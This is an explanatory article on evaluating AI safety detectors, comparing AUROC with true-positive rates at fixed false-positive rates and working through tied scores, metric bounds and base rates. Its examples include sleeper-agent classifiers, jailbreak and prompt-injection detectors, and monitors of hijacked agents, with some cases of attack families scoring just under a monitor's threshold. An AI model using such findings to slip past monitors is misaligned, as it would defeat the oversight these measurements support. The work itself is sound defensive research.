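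A fixed FPR suits a team that can handle only a limited number of false alarms. Suppose analysts can review 1,000 of an organisation's 100,000 daily agent sessions. If attacks are very rare, almost every flagged session is harmless, so the team can handle an FPR of about 1%. The TPR at 1% FPR is then the share of attacks the analysts will see.

A limit on reviews differs slightly from a limit on the FPR because correct alerts take up reviews too. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends choosing metrics partly by whether the decisions are independent or share a fixed budget of positive labels. For a known budget of *K* flags, it suggests precision and recall among the *K* highest-scoring cases. In the fifteen-case example, four reviews are enough to find four attacks, but finding the fifth takes nine reviews. When only one session in ten thousand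 is an attack, correct alerts use so little of the budget that recall within the budget is almost the same as TPR at the matching FPR.

The thresholds for the two metrics also come from different data. A team can find the threshold for a 1% FPR from harmless traffic alone and needs attacks only to measure the TPR. The team needs example attacks to find the threshold for a 95% TPR, and a type of attack missing from those examples does not affect the threshold. In both cases, the rates may change when the team applies the threshold to new data.

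### The case for very low false-positive rates

An influential argument for fixing a very low FPR comes from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, an attacker with access to a trained model uses scores to try to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. Records that were in the training data are the positive class. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that accuracy and AUROC are the wrong ways to judge such attacks.

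They compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05% on a balanced test, but only attack A reveals anything reliable about anybody. AUROC hardly registers attack A either. If it ranks 0.1% of the members above every non-member and orders the rest at random, counting pairs gives an AUROC of 0.5005. (The paper puts it at about 51%, which is too high.)

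The same arithmetic shows why the fixed FPR has to be so low. At an FPR of 1%, attack A has a TPR of about 1.1%, barely more than the 1% that random guessing would achieve. At an FPR of 0.001%, its TPR is about 0.1%, roughly a hundred times that of guessing.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem in a real attack, which judges a record to be a member if the model's error on it is small. They tested it on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. The attack's 60% accuracy on a balanced test came from recognising non-members, so that figure overstates the threat to privacy. The attack was right about all of the 1% of pictures that seemed least likely to be members, but only 48% of the 1% that seemed most likely to be. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0.

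They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, where the range from 0.001% to 0.01% takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. Research on these attacks has largely followed this advice. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes a focus on low FPRs as the convention in recent work. Its main metrics are the TPR at low FPR and the partial AUROC over the same region, and it includes the full AUROC mainly for comparison with earlier studies.

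*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone with a background in data privacy, recommends the same practice for classifiers that detect misaligned AI systems. It responds to a blog post by Anthropic about detecting sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. All the classifiers had AUROCs of around 99% in two of Anthropic's graphs and between 97% and 99% in a third, so AUROC did little to separate them. Anthropic also enlarged the part of the ROC curves with FPRs from 0 to 5%, which let readers estimate the TPR at 1% FPR but not at 0.1%. The LessWrong post recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, plus an ROC curve on logarithmic axes. A reply provided both for Anthropic's classifiers.

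The analogy with privacy holds only in part. A privacy attacker loses nothing by making no guess about most people, so a TPR of 0.1% without false positives counts as a success. A safety detector with the same TPR would miss 999 attacks in 1,000. The better reason to require a low FPR in safety work is the volume of harmless traffic. On a million harmless prompts a day, an FPR of 5% means 50,000 false alarms, while an FPR of 0.1% means 1,000. The TPR at that FPR also has to be high in absolute terms, because a detector that beats random guessing a hundredfold at an FPR of 0.1% still misses 90% of attacks.

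The TPR at a low FPR doesn't measure how many more false positives it would take to catch the missed attacks, which matters when even one miss could be a disaster. If a classifier has a TPR of 80% at 0.1% FPR, the remaining attacks could score just below the threshold, where a slightly larger review budget would catch them, or they could score lower than almost all harmless traffic. Reporting the FPR at a high TPR as well would distinguish these cases.

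### Tied scores and yes-or-no judges

Both metrics assume that some threshold comes close to the required rate. This assumption can fail when cases have tied scores, because a threshold flags either all the tied cases or none of them.

A judge that answers only yes or no is the extreme case. The yes-or-no version of the example detector has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3. It can catch 95% of the attacks only by flagging the "no" answers too, so its FPR at 95% TPR is 1. It can keep its FPR below 1% only by flagging nothing, so its TPR at 1% FPR is 0. Both results make the detector look useless, although it catches four out of five attacks.

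Some software avoids these extremes by drawing straight lines between the operating points. For this judge, the line gives an FPR of 0.825 at 95% TPR. A team could reach this rate only by flagging every "yes" and a random three quarters of the "no" answers, which few would consider.

Detectors with numerical scores can have the same problem. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) tested a privacy attack that, like the one above, treats a small model error as a sign of membership. About 3,500 records outside the training data had an error of exactly zero, the most suspicious value possible. Any threshold that flagged at least one record also flagged all of these, so the lowest achievable FPR was about 33%, and the paper has no result for this attack at 1% FPR.

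King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* that a language-model judge that states its own confidence can also produce large ties. They recorded an AI agent's sessions, along with the requests its tools made to the operating system's kernel, and tested how well different detectors spotted attacks in the records. One comparison used 1,871 sessions with third-party tools, some of which the researchers had tampered with. An attack took effect in 731 sessions, and the other 1,140 counted as negatives.

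The judge in this comparison was Qwen3-80B, an open-weight language model. It classified each session as benign or malicious, with a confidence from 0 to 100. A malicious verdict with 95% confidence became a score of 0.95, and a benign verdict with the same confidence became 0.05. The researchers compared it with a Llama model fine-tuned for the task, a Cisco scanner that searches tool descriptions for known patterns, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

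| Detector | TPR and FPR at its own threshold | TPR, FPR up to 1% | TPR, FPR up to 5% | TPR, FPR up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.922 at 3.8% | 0.862 | 0.936 | 0.970 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.981 at 2.6% | 0.822 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-80B judge | 0.732 at 7.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.733 |
| Cisco scanner | 0.159 at 16.3% | none | none | none |

The scanner gives only a yes or a no, so it has no results at the fixed false-positive limits of 1% and 5%. The judge catches 73% of the attacks at its own threshold but fewer than 1% at these two stricter limits. The drop comes from how King and colleagues set the thresholds. They used the 11th highest negative score for the 1% limit and the 57th highest for the 5% limit, and flagged only sessions that scored above the threshold. Both scores were 0.95 and no negative session scored higher, so at least 57 negatives, or 5% of the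 total, were tied at 0.95. Excluding the tied group left only about five of the 731 attacks above the threshold.

For the 10% limit, the threshold was the 114th highest negative score, which was 0.05. The judge then flagged everything above 0.05, which gave an actual FPR of 7.28% and almost the same operating point as before. At the two stricter limits, its actual FPR was 0. King and colleagues report these actual rates, which readers need to see that the 1% and 5% limits tested the same threshold. The figure of 0.007 is a valid concern for anyone who needs an FPR below 5% from this judge as it stands, but it does not mean that the judge cannot recognise attacks.

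One remedy is to get finer scores from the model. King and colleagues scored the fine-tuned Llama by the relative probabilities it gave to the words "malicious" and "benign", much as McKenzie and colleagues did with their judge. This gives a continuous score, and the fine-tuned model kept a TPR of 0.822 at the 1% limit. The scoring method may explain only part of the difference from the Qwen judge, because the Llama was also trained on labelled sessions and received only the kernel records, while the Qwen judge received the agent's transcripts as well.

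Changing the prompt is a less reliable way to move a yes-or-no judge to another operating point. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave a Llama judge four prompts for spotting malicious instructions hidden in emails, documents and other data. With one prompt it caught 11% of them at an FPR of 1.4%, and with another it caught 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. Each prompt produces only one point and may order the cases differently, so the four points do not form a single detector's ROC curve. There may also be no prompt that gives an FPR of exactly 1%.

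To compare such a judge with a probe, researchers can adjust the probe's threshold until its FPR matches the judge's. Fomin did this with the best judge prompt he considered usable, which had an FPR of 3.5%. At that FPR, the judge caught 46.0% of the hidden instructions and the probe caught 68.2%.

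## Why the two metrics can disagree

AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, while the FPR at a fixed TPR comes from a single point on it. In the fifteen-case example, each of the five harmful scores can serve as a threshold. At 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the FPR is 0 because no harmless case scores that high. At 0.35, it is 0.40. These five FPRs average 0.08, and the detector's AUROC is 1 minus that average, or 0.92. The FPR at 95% TPR is the last of the five, 0.40.

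### One term of an average

The same sum works for any detector. If we use one harmful case's score as the threshold, the FPR is the share of harmless cases that outscore it, which is also the share of its pairs that the detector puts in the wrong order. Averaging over the harmful cases gives the share of all pairs in the wrong order, or 1 − AUROC. With FPR(*q*) for the FPR at a TPR of *q*,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \int_0^1 \text{FPR}(q)\, dq$$

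The equation is exact when no harmful case ties with a harmless one, because a tied pair counts in full towards the FPR but only half towards AUROC. The equation corresponds to cutting the area above the ROC curve into horizontal strips. The strip at height *q* runs from the left edge to the curve, so its length is FPR(*q*).

Suppose a test set has 100 attacks, of which 95 score above every harmless case and five score below every harmless case. The average FPR across the attacks is 0.05, so the AUROC is 0.95. The FPR at 95% TPR is 0, because that metric allows five misses. If one more attack falls below every harmless case, the AUROC drops only to 0.94, because each attack has a weight of 1/100. The FPR at 95% TPR rises from 0 to 1, because the attack ranked 95th now scores below all the harmless cases.

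### How far apart the two numbers can be

AUROC fixes the average FPR across all TPRs, so it limits the FPR at any one TPR. Let *A* be the AUROC, *b* the required TPR and *f* the FPR at that TPR. Lowering the threshold never reduces the FPR, so the FPR is at least *f* at every TPR above *b* and at most *f* at every TPR below it.

The TPRs above *b* make up a share 1 − *b* of the range, so they contribute at least (1 − *b*)*f* to the average. That contribution cannot exceed the whole average, 1 − *A*, which gives an upper limit for *f*. For the lower limit, the TPRs below *b* contribute at most *bf*, and those above it at most 1 − *b*, because no FPR exceeds 1. So 1 − *A* is at most *bf* + 1 − *b*. Rearranging both inequalities gives

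$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{A}{b}\right) \;\le\; f \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-A}{1-b}\right)$$

| AUROC | FPR at 80% TPR | FPR at 90% TPR | FPR at 95% TPR | FPR at 99% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.04 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.999 | 0 to 0.005 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.10 |

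An AUROC of 0.95 does not constrain the FPR at 95% TPR, as the example with 100 attacks showed. At 90% TPR, the FPR can be anywhere from 0 to 0.50. It is 0 if 95% of attacks score above all harmless cases and the rest score below them all. It is 0.50 if slightly fewer than 90% of attacks score above all harmless cases and the rest score near the harmless median. Both detectors have an AUROC of about 0.95.

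The fifteen-case detector has an AUROC of 0.92. At 80% TPR, its FPR can range from 0, at the highest threshold that gives that TPR, to 0.40, at the lowest.

To guarantee an FPR of at most 1% at 95% TPR from AUROC alone, a team would need an AUROC of at least 0.9995. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, 0.9975 would be enough. The 0.9995 requirement is stricter because it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed.

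Swapping the two classes gives a matching limit for the TPR at a fixed FPR. At an FPR of *a*, the detector misses at most a share (1 − *A*)/*a* of the attacks, where *A* is the AUROC. At an FPR of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 therefore misses at most 10% of attacks, and one with an AUROC of 0.995 misses at most 50%. If the AUROC is 0.99 or below, the limit is at least 100%, so it doesn't rule out any miss rate.

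### Three detectors with the same AUROC

The detectors that produce these limits have unusual score distributions, but the metrics can also disagree when scores are normally distributed. For example, three detectors could have normal scores for both classes, with harmless scores having mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation *s* of the harmful scores is 0.5 for the narrow detector, 1 for the even one and 2 for the wide one. By the formula for unequal spreads, each detector has an AUROC of 0.95 if its harmful mean is μ = 1.645 × √(1 + *s*²).

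The threshold that catches 95% of attacks is then μ − 1.645*s*, and the FPR is the share of the standard normal distribution above it. The threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.326 for all three, so the TPR is Φ((μ − 2.326)/*s*).

| Detector | *s* | μ | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.95 | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Even | 1 | 2.33 | 0.95 | 24.8% | 50.0% |
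| Wide | 2 | 3.68 | 0.95 | 34.9% | 75.0% |

The detectors have the same AUROC, but the narrow one has the lowest FPR at 95% TPR and the wide one has the highest. Ranking them by TPR at 1% FPR reverses the order.

The wide detector gives many attacks scores that hardly any harmless case reaches, so it does well under a strict limit on false alarms. But it scores some attacks so low that catching them means flagging a third of harmless traffic. The narrow detector gives nearly every attack a moderately high score. Few attacks score above the most suspicious 1% of harmless cases, but few score far below them.

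Their ROC curves cross, as the TPRs at several FPRs show:

| FPR | Narrow | Even | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.222 | 0.616 |
| 1% | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 5% | 0.651 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.885 |
| 20% | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.922 |

The wide detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge, then bends and rises slowly towards the top. The narrow detector's curve starts low, climbs steeply between FPRs of 1% and 10%, and crosses above the wide detector's curve at an FPR of 11%, where both detectors catch 89% of attacks. The even detector's curve lies between the other two for most of its length. The area between the wide and narrow curves is the same on both sides of the crossing, so those two detectors have equal AUROCs.

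If one detector's ROC curve never falls below another's, the first detector has at least as high an AUROC and does at least as well at every fixed TPR or FPR. The two metrics can therefore rank detectors in opposite orders only if the curves cross. The curves never cross when each detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in the two classes, so AUROC is then enough to choose the better detector. Real detectors may or may not meet this condition, so it has to be checked by measurement.

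### An attack family just below the threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues measured a more extreme case than the narrow detector. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's representation inside the model with those of stored harmful and harmless prompts.

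On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of 500 jailbreaks. The researchers had set its threshold on real users' harmless prompts, aiming for an FPR of 5%. On 500 new harmless prompts of the same kind, the FPR was 5.4%, and MTK caught only 11.4% of the jailbreaks. With a slightly lower threshold, the FPR was 7.6% and MTK caught all of them. Lowering the threshold therefore flagged 11 more harmless prompts and 443 more jailbreaks.

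These two operating points almost determine the AUROC by themselves. Up to an FPR of 0.054, the TPR lies between 0 and 0.114. Over the next 0.022 it lies between 0.114 and 1, and over the remaining 0.924 it equals 1. The area under the curve is therefore at least

$$0.022 \times 0.114 + 0.924 \approx 0.927$$

and at most

$$0.054 \times 0.114 + 0.022 + 0.924 \approx 0.952$$

A detector that misses 89% of an attack family at its chosen threshold can still have an AUROC above 0.9. In this case the AUROC almost had to be that high, which is consistent with the reported 0.942.

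By the averaging formula, an AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts outscore an attack in the family. If the attacks all scored about the same, a threshold with an FPR slightly above 5.8% would catch nearly all of them, and one with an FPR slightly below 5.8%, like MTK's, would miss nearly all of them.

The equal-spread normal model would have greatly overestimated both MTK's TPR at a low FPR and its FPR at a high TPR. With an AUROC of 0.942, the model predicts a TPR of 73% at an FPR of 5.4%, but MTK's TPR was 11%. It also predicts an FPR of 28% at 95% TPR, but MTK's FPR was at most 7.6%. A paper that reported only the FPR at 95% TPR would have made MTK look unusually good at detecting this family. Tehabsim and colleagues ran a similar check and found that several families with a high AUROC had much lower TPRs than the normal model predicts.

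Results for other families on Llama-2 also show that AUROC is a poor guide to the TPR at this threshold. MTK caught 76.8% of one family, with an AUROC of 0.936, and 54.8% of another, with an AUROC of 0.895. Both AUROCs are lower than that of the family it mostly missed. For 850 different harmful requests written in the missed family's format, the AUROC was 0.940 and the TPR was 11.2%. When the researchers removed the part of the prompt that characterises the format, the AUROC rose only to 0.979, but the TPR rose to 93.5%.

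### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a low TPR. One is a ranking failure, in which the detector orders the cases badly. HiddenDetect, another of the four detectors, had an AUROC of 0.090 for the same family on Llama-3, so harmless prompts scored higher than the attacks in 91% of pairs. With an AUROC that low, any threshold that caught 95% of the family would flag at least 90% of harmless prompts.

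In an operating-point failure, attacks generally score higher than benign inputs but still fall below the threshold. MTK's result on Llama-2 is one example. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the attack family but caught 0.2% of its attacks at an FPR of 3.2%.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A ranking failure requires a different detector, or at least better scores. For an operating-point failure, a team can also consider lowering the threshold. On Llama-2, that would raise the FPR by 2.2 percentage points, or about 22,000 extra false alarms per million harmless prompts. On Llama-3, the increase is less certain. MTK could catch half the family with an FPR of at most 16.4%, but many teams would still find that upper limit far too high.

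The two kinds of failure are not sharply distinct. A linear probe on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.882 and a TPR of 0.2% for this family, which could be described as either a mediocre ranking or a badly placed threshold. To count cases with a respectable AUROC but poor detection, the researchers looked for families with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 0.20 at the nominal 5% FPR. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one such family with 50 or more prompts. Nine still did after excluding the family described above.

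Some ROC curves also cross in the averages over all twelve families. Besides the four internal detectors, the study included a simple baseline that scores how improbable a prompt's text is.

| Model | Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 1% FPR target | Mean TPR, 5% FPR target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 |
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 0.125 | 0.570 |
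| Llama-2 | Improbable-text baseline | 0.574 | 0.171 | 0.252 |

On Llama-3, MTK beats the linear probe on AUROC and at the 5% FPR target, but the probe catches more than twice as many attacks at the 1% target. The probe's actual FPR there was 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for MTK, so a looser threshold does not explain its lead.

On Llama-2, a baseline with an AUROC not far above chance catches more attacks at the 1% target than MTK does. The baseline caught every prompt in one family at that target, while its AUROC for the other eleven averaged about 0.54. It resembles the privacy attack that is highly accurate for a few people and near chance for the rest. It would still be an odd choice over MTK unless that one family were the main concern. The averages also give a family of 19 prompts as much weight as one of 500, so small families add noise to all these figures.

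Another result is weaker evidence that the metrics can disagree. When the researchers reran MTK on Mistral with 50 random seeds, which changed its stored prompts among other things, the TPR for the often-missed family ranged from 0 to 1, while the AUROC averaged over all twelve families stayed fairly stable. A large change in one family's AUROC can have little effect on that average, so the often-missed family's own AUROC may have changed a good deal too.

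### Small gaps near the top of the scale

The metrics can also agree on which detector is better but seem to disagree about how much better it is. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* fitted probes to 12 small language models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each. The mean-difference probe scores a prompt along the line from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Another probe starts from that line and rotates it to increase a smoothed count of correctly ordered pairs, so it is trained directly for a high AUROC.

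Averaged over the models, the mean-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.975 and the pair-ordering probe 0.982. Their TPRs at 1% FPR were 0.706 and 0.797. The gap in TPR is about 13 times the gap in AUROC, and the paper concludes that AUROC alone is the wrong summary for detectors with an AUROC this close to 1.

The ratio overstates how much the two metrics disagree, because small differences in AUROC near 1 can correspond to large differences in TPR. In the equal-spread normal model, AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982 correspond to TPRs of 0.672 and 0.739 at 1% FPR, a gap of 0.067. Under this model, the difference in AUROC therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the measured TPR gap of 0.091.

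Comparing all the main detectors in the paper in the same way shows where AUROC is a poor guide. The comparison includes the three text classifiers and another probe, Latent Guard. The guaranteed TPR comes from the limit for a fixed FPR.

| Detector | AUROC | Guaranteed TPR at 1% FPR | TPR in the normal model | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.932 |
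| Pair-ordering probe | 0.982 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.797 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.975 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.706 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.304 |

AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR rank these six detectors identically. For five of them, the normal model predicts the TPR fairly well, though slightly too low. The exception is ShieldGemma, which misses about 70% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR, while the model predicts 56%. The hardest harmless prompts in the test set account for much of this difference. The paper is right that a reader who saw only ShieldGemma's AUROC of 0.939 would be unlikely to guess a TPR of 0.304.

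In the score distributions for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, one of the models, the mean-difference probe's highest harmless scores overlap the harmful ones. The threshold for a 1% FPR falls inside this overlap, so the TPR is 0.654. The pair-ordering probe shrinks the overlap and raises the TPR to 0.834, while AUROC rises from 0.975 to 0.988.

Applying a mean-difference probe fitted to the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version produced a larger drop. A probe fitted directly to the instruction-tuned version had an AUROC of 0.979 and a TPR of 0.751 at 1% FPR. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.922, which many readers would still call good, but its TPR at 1% FPR was 0.175. The normal model predicts a TPR of about 0.37 at that AUROC, so compression near the top of the AUROC scale explains only part of the drop.

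Within a single model, the two metrics sometimes rank probes differently, but the differences are too small to mean much. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a probe that measures angles between activations had a slightly higher AUROC than the pair-ordering probe (0.989 against 0.988) but a lower TPR (0.809 against 0.857). The 95% confidence intervals for the two TPRs overlap heavily. The test set had 750 harmless prompts, so only seven or eight of them determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

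### Using the limits to check published results

A reader who knows a detector's AUROC and one of its operating points can check whether they fit together. The quickest way is to count pairs. Every missed attack scores below every flagged harmless case, so all the pairs between those two groups are in the wrong order. Every caught attack outscores every harmless case that the detector passes, so those pairs are in the right order. For any threshold on any set of scores,

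$$\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{FPR}) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1-(1-\text{TPR})\,\text{FPR}$$

These are the earlier limits in another form. If published figures break them, they cannot all describe the same scores.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports a result that breaks the mathematical limits linking the two metrics. The paper proposes detectors that score a whole conversation instead of one message at a time. In a diagnostic test, separate from its main claims, it compares 750 conversations that escalate towards harm with 132 ordinary ones of the same length. For a small neural network trained on signals from each turn, it reports an AUROC of 0.9917 and an FPR of 0.4545 at 90% TPR. On a single ROC curve, that FPR would limit the AUROC to about 0.955.

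With an AUROC of 0.9917, the FPR at 90% TPR can be at most 0.0083/0.10 = 0.083, or 10 of the 132 ordinary conversations. The reported FPR of 0.4545 corresponds to 60 of the 132. Tied scores cannot explain the difference. Even if every wrongly ordered pair were a tie, which would lower AUROC by only half as much, the limit would double to 0.166. Uncertainty in AUROC cannot explain it either, because both figures come from the same 882 conversations. An FPR of 0.4545 at 90% TPR would also cap AUROC at 0.955, below the reported confidence interval of 0.9865 to 0.9960.

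If the AUROC and the 60 false alarms are correct, the 90% TPR figure has to change. A threshold that flags 60 ordinary conversations can miss at most 13 of the 750 escalating ones, because more misses would put too many pairs in the wrong order for that AUROC. Its TPR on these conversations would therefore have to be at least 98%.

A threshold chosen on other data would explain this mismatch. The paper's general procedure sets the threshold on a separate validation set, so that it catches 90% of the harmful conversations there, and then counts the harmless conversations that score above it in other data. Mishra and colleagues write that the diagnostic tests use the same metrics, but they do not say which conversations they used to set the threshold for this test. If they used other data, 0.4545 is the FPR at a threshold chosen on one dataset and applied unchanged to another. That rate is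 useful to know, but it is a different metric from the FPR at 90% TPR. The paper does not establish that this happened, and a calculation error would produce the same mismatch.

The paper has similar mismatches elsewhere. In the same diagnostic test, a version of the network without a correction for conversation length has a perfect AUROC of 1.0000 but an FPR of 1.0000 at the nominal 90% TPR. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to saturation, where the network gives every conversation a score close to 1. Saturation alone can't explain the mismatch, because if every harmful conversation outscores every harmless one, some threshold separates them perfectly, however close the scores are. The threshold used could still miss that narrow gap because it was chosen on other data or because of rounding.

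The researchers give the same explanation for a version that uses only one kind of signal and has both an AUROC and an FPR of 1.000 on the main benchmark. In this case they do say that they set the threshold on the validation set, so the two figures are compatible. The threshold must have caught all the harmful test conversations, and the 90% in the column heading is the true-positive rate they aimed for on the validation set.

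The hardest case to explain is Qwen3Guard, an open-weight safety classifier that the paper tests on conversations written by people. Its AUROC of 0.997 allows an FPR of at most 0.03 at 90% TPR, yet the FPR in the table is 1.000. According to the caption, the FPR was computed on those same conversations, and the paper does not comment on the mismatch. Readers could judge the classifier useless or nearly perfect, depending on which metric they looked at. Publishing the actual TPR next to each FPR would show whether the threshold or the calculation caused the mismatch.

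## What rare harm does to both metrics

If harm becomes rarer and nothing else changes, AUROC and the FPR at a fixed TPR both stay the same, but a smaller share of the detector's alerts is correct. To work out that share, a team needs the prevalence as well as the detector's error rates.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. With a prevalence of π, harmful cases that the detector flags make up a share π · TPR of all cases, and harmless cases that it flags make up a share (1 − π) · FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

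$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the prevalence is 0.1%, the TPR 90% and the FPR 1%. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%, which means about 11 false alerts for every true one. Precision is this low despite the 1% FPR because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

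Dividing true alerts by false alerts gives a simpler form of the same rule:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% increases the ratio of true positives to false positives by a ninth and precision from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving the FPR instead doubles the ratio and raises precision to 15.3%. When harm is rare, high precision is therefore possible only near the left edge of the ROC curve, where the FPR is very small.

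The FPR at 95% TPR can be used directly in the precision formula, but AUROC alone doesn't determine that FPR. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can have an FPR anywhere from 0 to 20% at 95% TPR. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision at that TPR could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. If its scores followed the equal-spread normal model, the FPR would be 5% and the precision 1.9%.

A team can also start from the precision *P* it needs and solve for the FPR:

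$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

At a prevalence of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, the FPR has to be about 0.09% for half the alerts to be true. The table gives the required FPR for other targets at the same TPR.

| Prevalence | 10% of alerts true | 50% of alerts true | 90% of alerts true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.81% | 0.090% | 0.010% |
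| 0.01% | 0.081% | 0.0090% | 0.0010% |

As a rule of thumb, the FPR must be no higher than the prevalence for half the alerts to be true. Confirming an FPR that low takes many harmless test cases.

### The base-rate problem in intrusion detection

This problem also arises in computer security. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that watch computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare something is when judging what a positive test means.

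The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small site with a few dozen users. Its computers write a million log records a day, and two daily intrusions each affect about ten records, so about 2 in 100,000 records are intrusive. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that flagged every intrusive record would have a precision of 66%, and one that flagged 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector flagged every intrusive record.

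Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most about one false alarm for every true one. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before that point. When he compared his requirement with published results, he found that some detectors came close to it, but the FPRs of several others were ten to a thousand times too high.

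He treated ten log records as one event and left open which unit of analysis is right. The same question comes up with chat traffic, because prevalence and FPR must refer to the same unit. If one conversation in 1,000 contains one harmful message and each conversation has 20 messages, one message in 20,000 is harmful. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% per message would flag about 2% of harmless conversations if its errors were independent. Combining the per-message FPR with the per-conversation prevalence would make its alerts look far more reliable than they are.

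### A detector of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect for detectors of hijacked AI agents, meaning agents that followed instructions an attacker planted in an email, web page or other tool output. They used AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five domains, including banking and email. Their test pool had 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 hard negatives, harmless sessions that are hard to tell from hijacked ones. They measured each detector's TPR and FPR on this pool, then used Bayes' rule to calculate its precision at lower attack rates.

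One detector is a logistic regression that reads which tools the agent called and simple features of its behaviour, such as session length. Its AUROC is 0.879. At the threshold set on the training data, it caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions. In the test pool, where about half the sessions are attacks, those rates give a precision of about 0.80. At an attack rate of 2%, the same rates give a precision of 0.076. Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 would be attacks, and analysts would get 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be correct. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision falls to 0.004.

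The researchers also tested a recurrent neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, a classifier that reads the full text, and AlignmentCheck. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It has its own rule for when to flag a session.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
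|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |
| Full-text classifier | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | 1.000 | 15 |

The recurrent network's precision is three times that of the logistic regression, although its AUROC is only 0.057 higher. Part of the precision gap arises because the network's threshold caught 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%. The full-text classifier's apparently ideal results may come from learning templates, because the language model that generated AgentDrift used a different one for each kind of session. For example, the string "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones.

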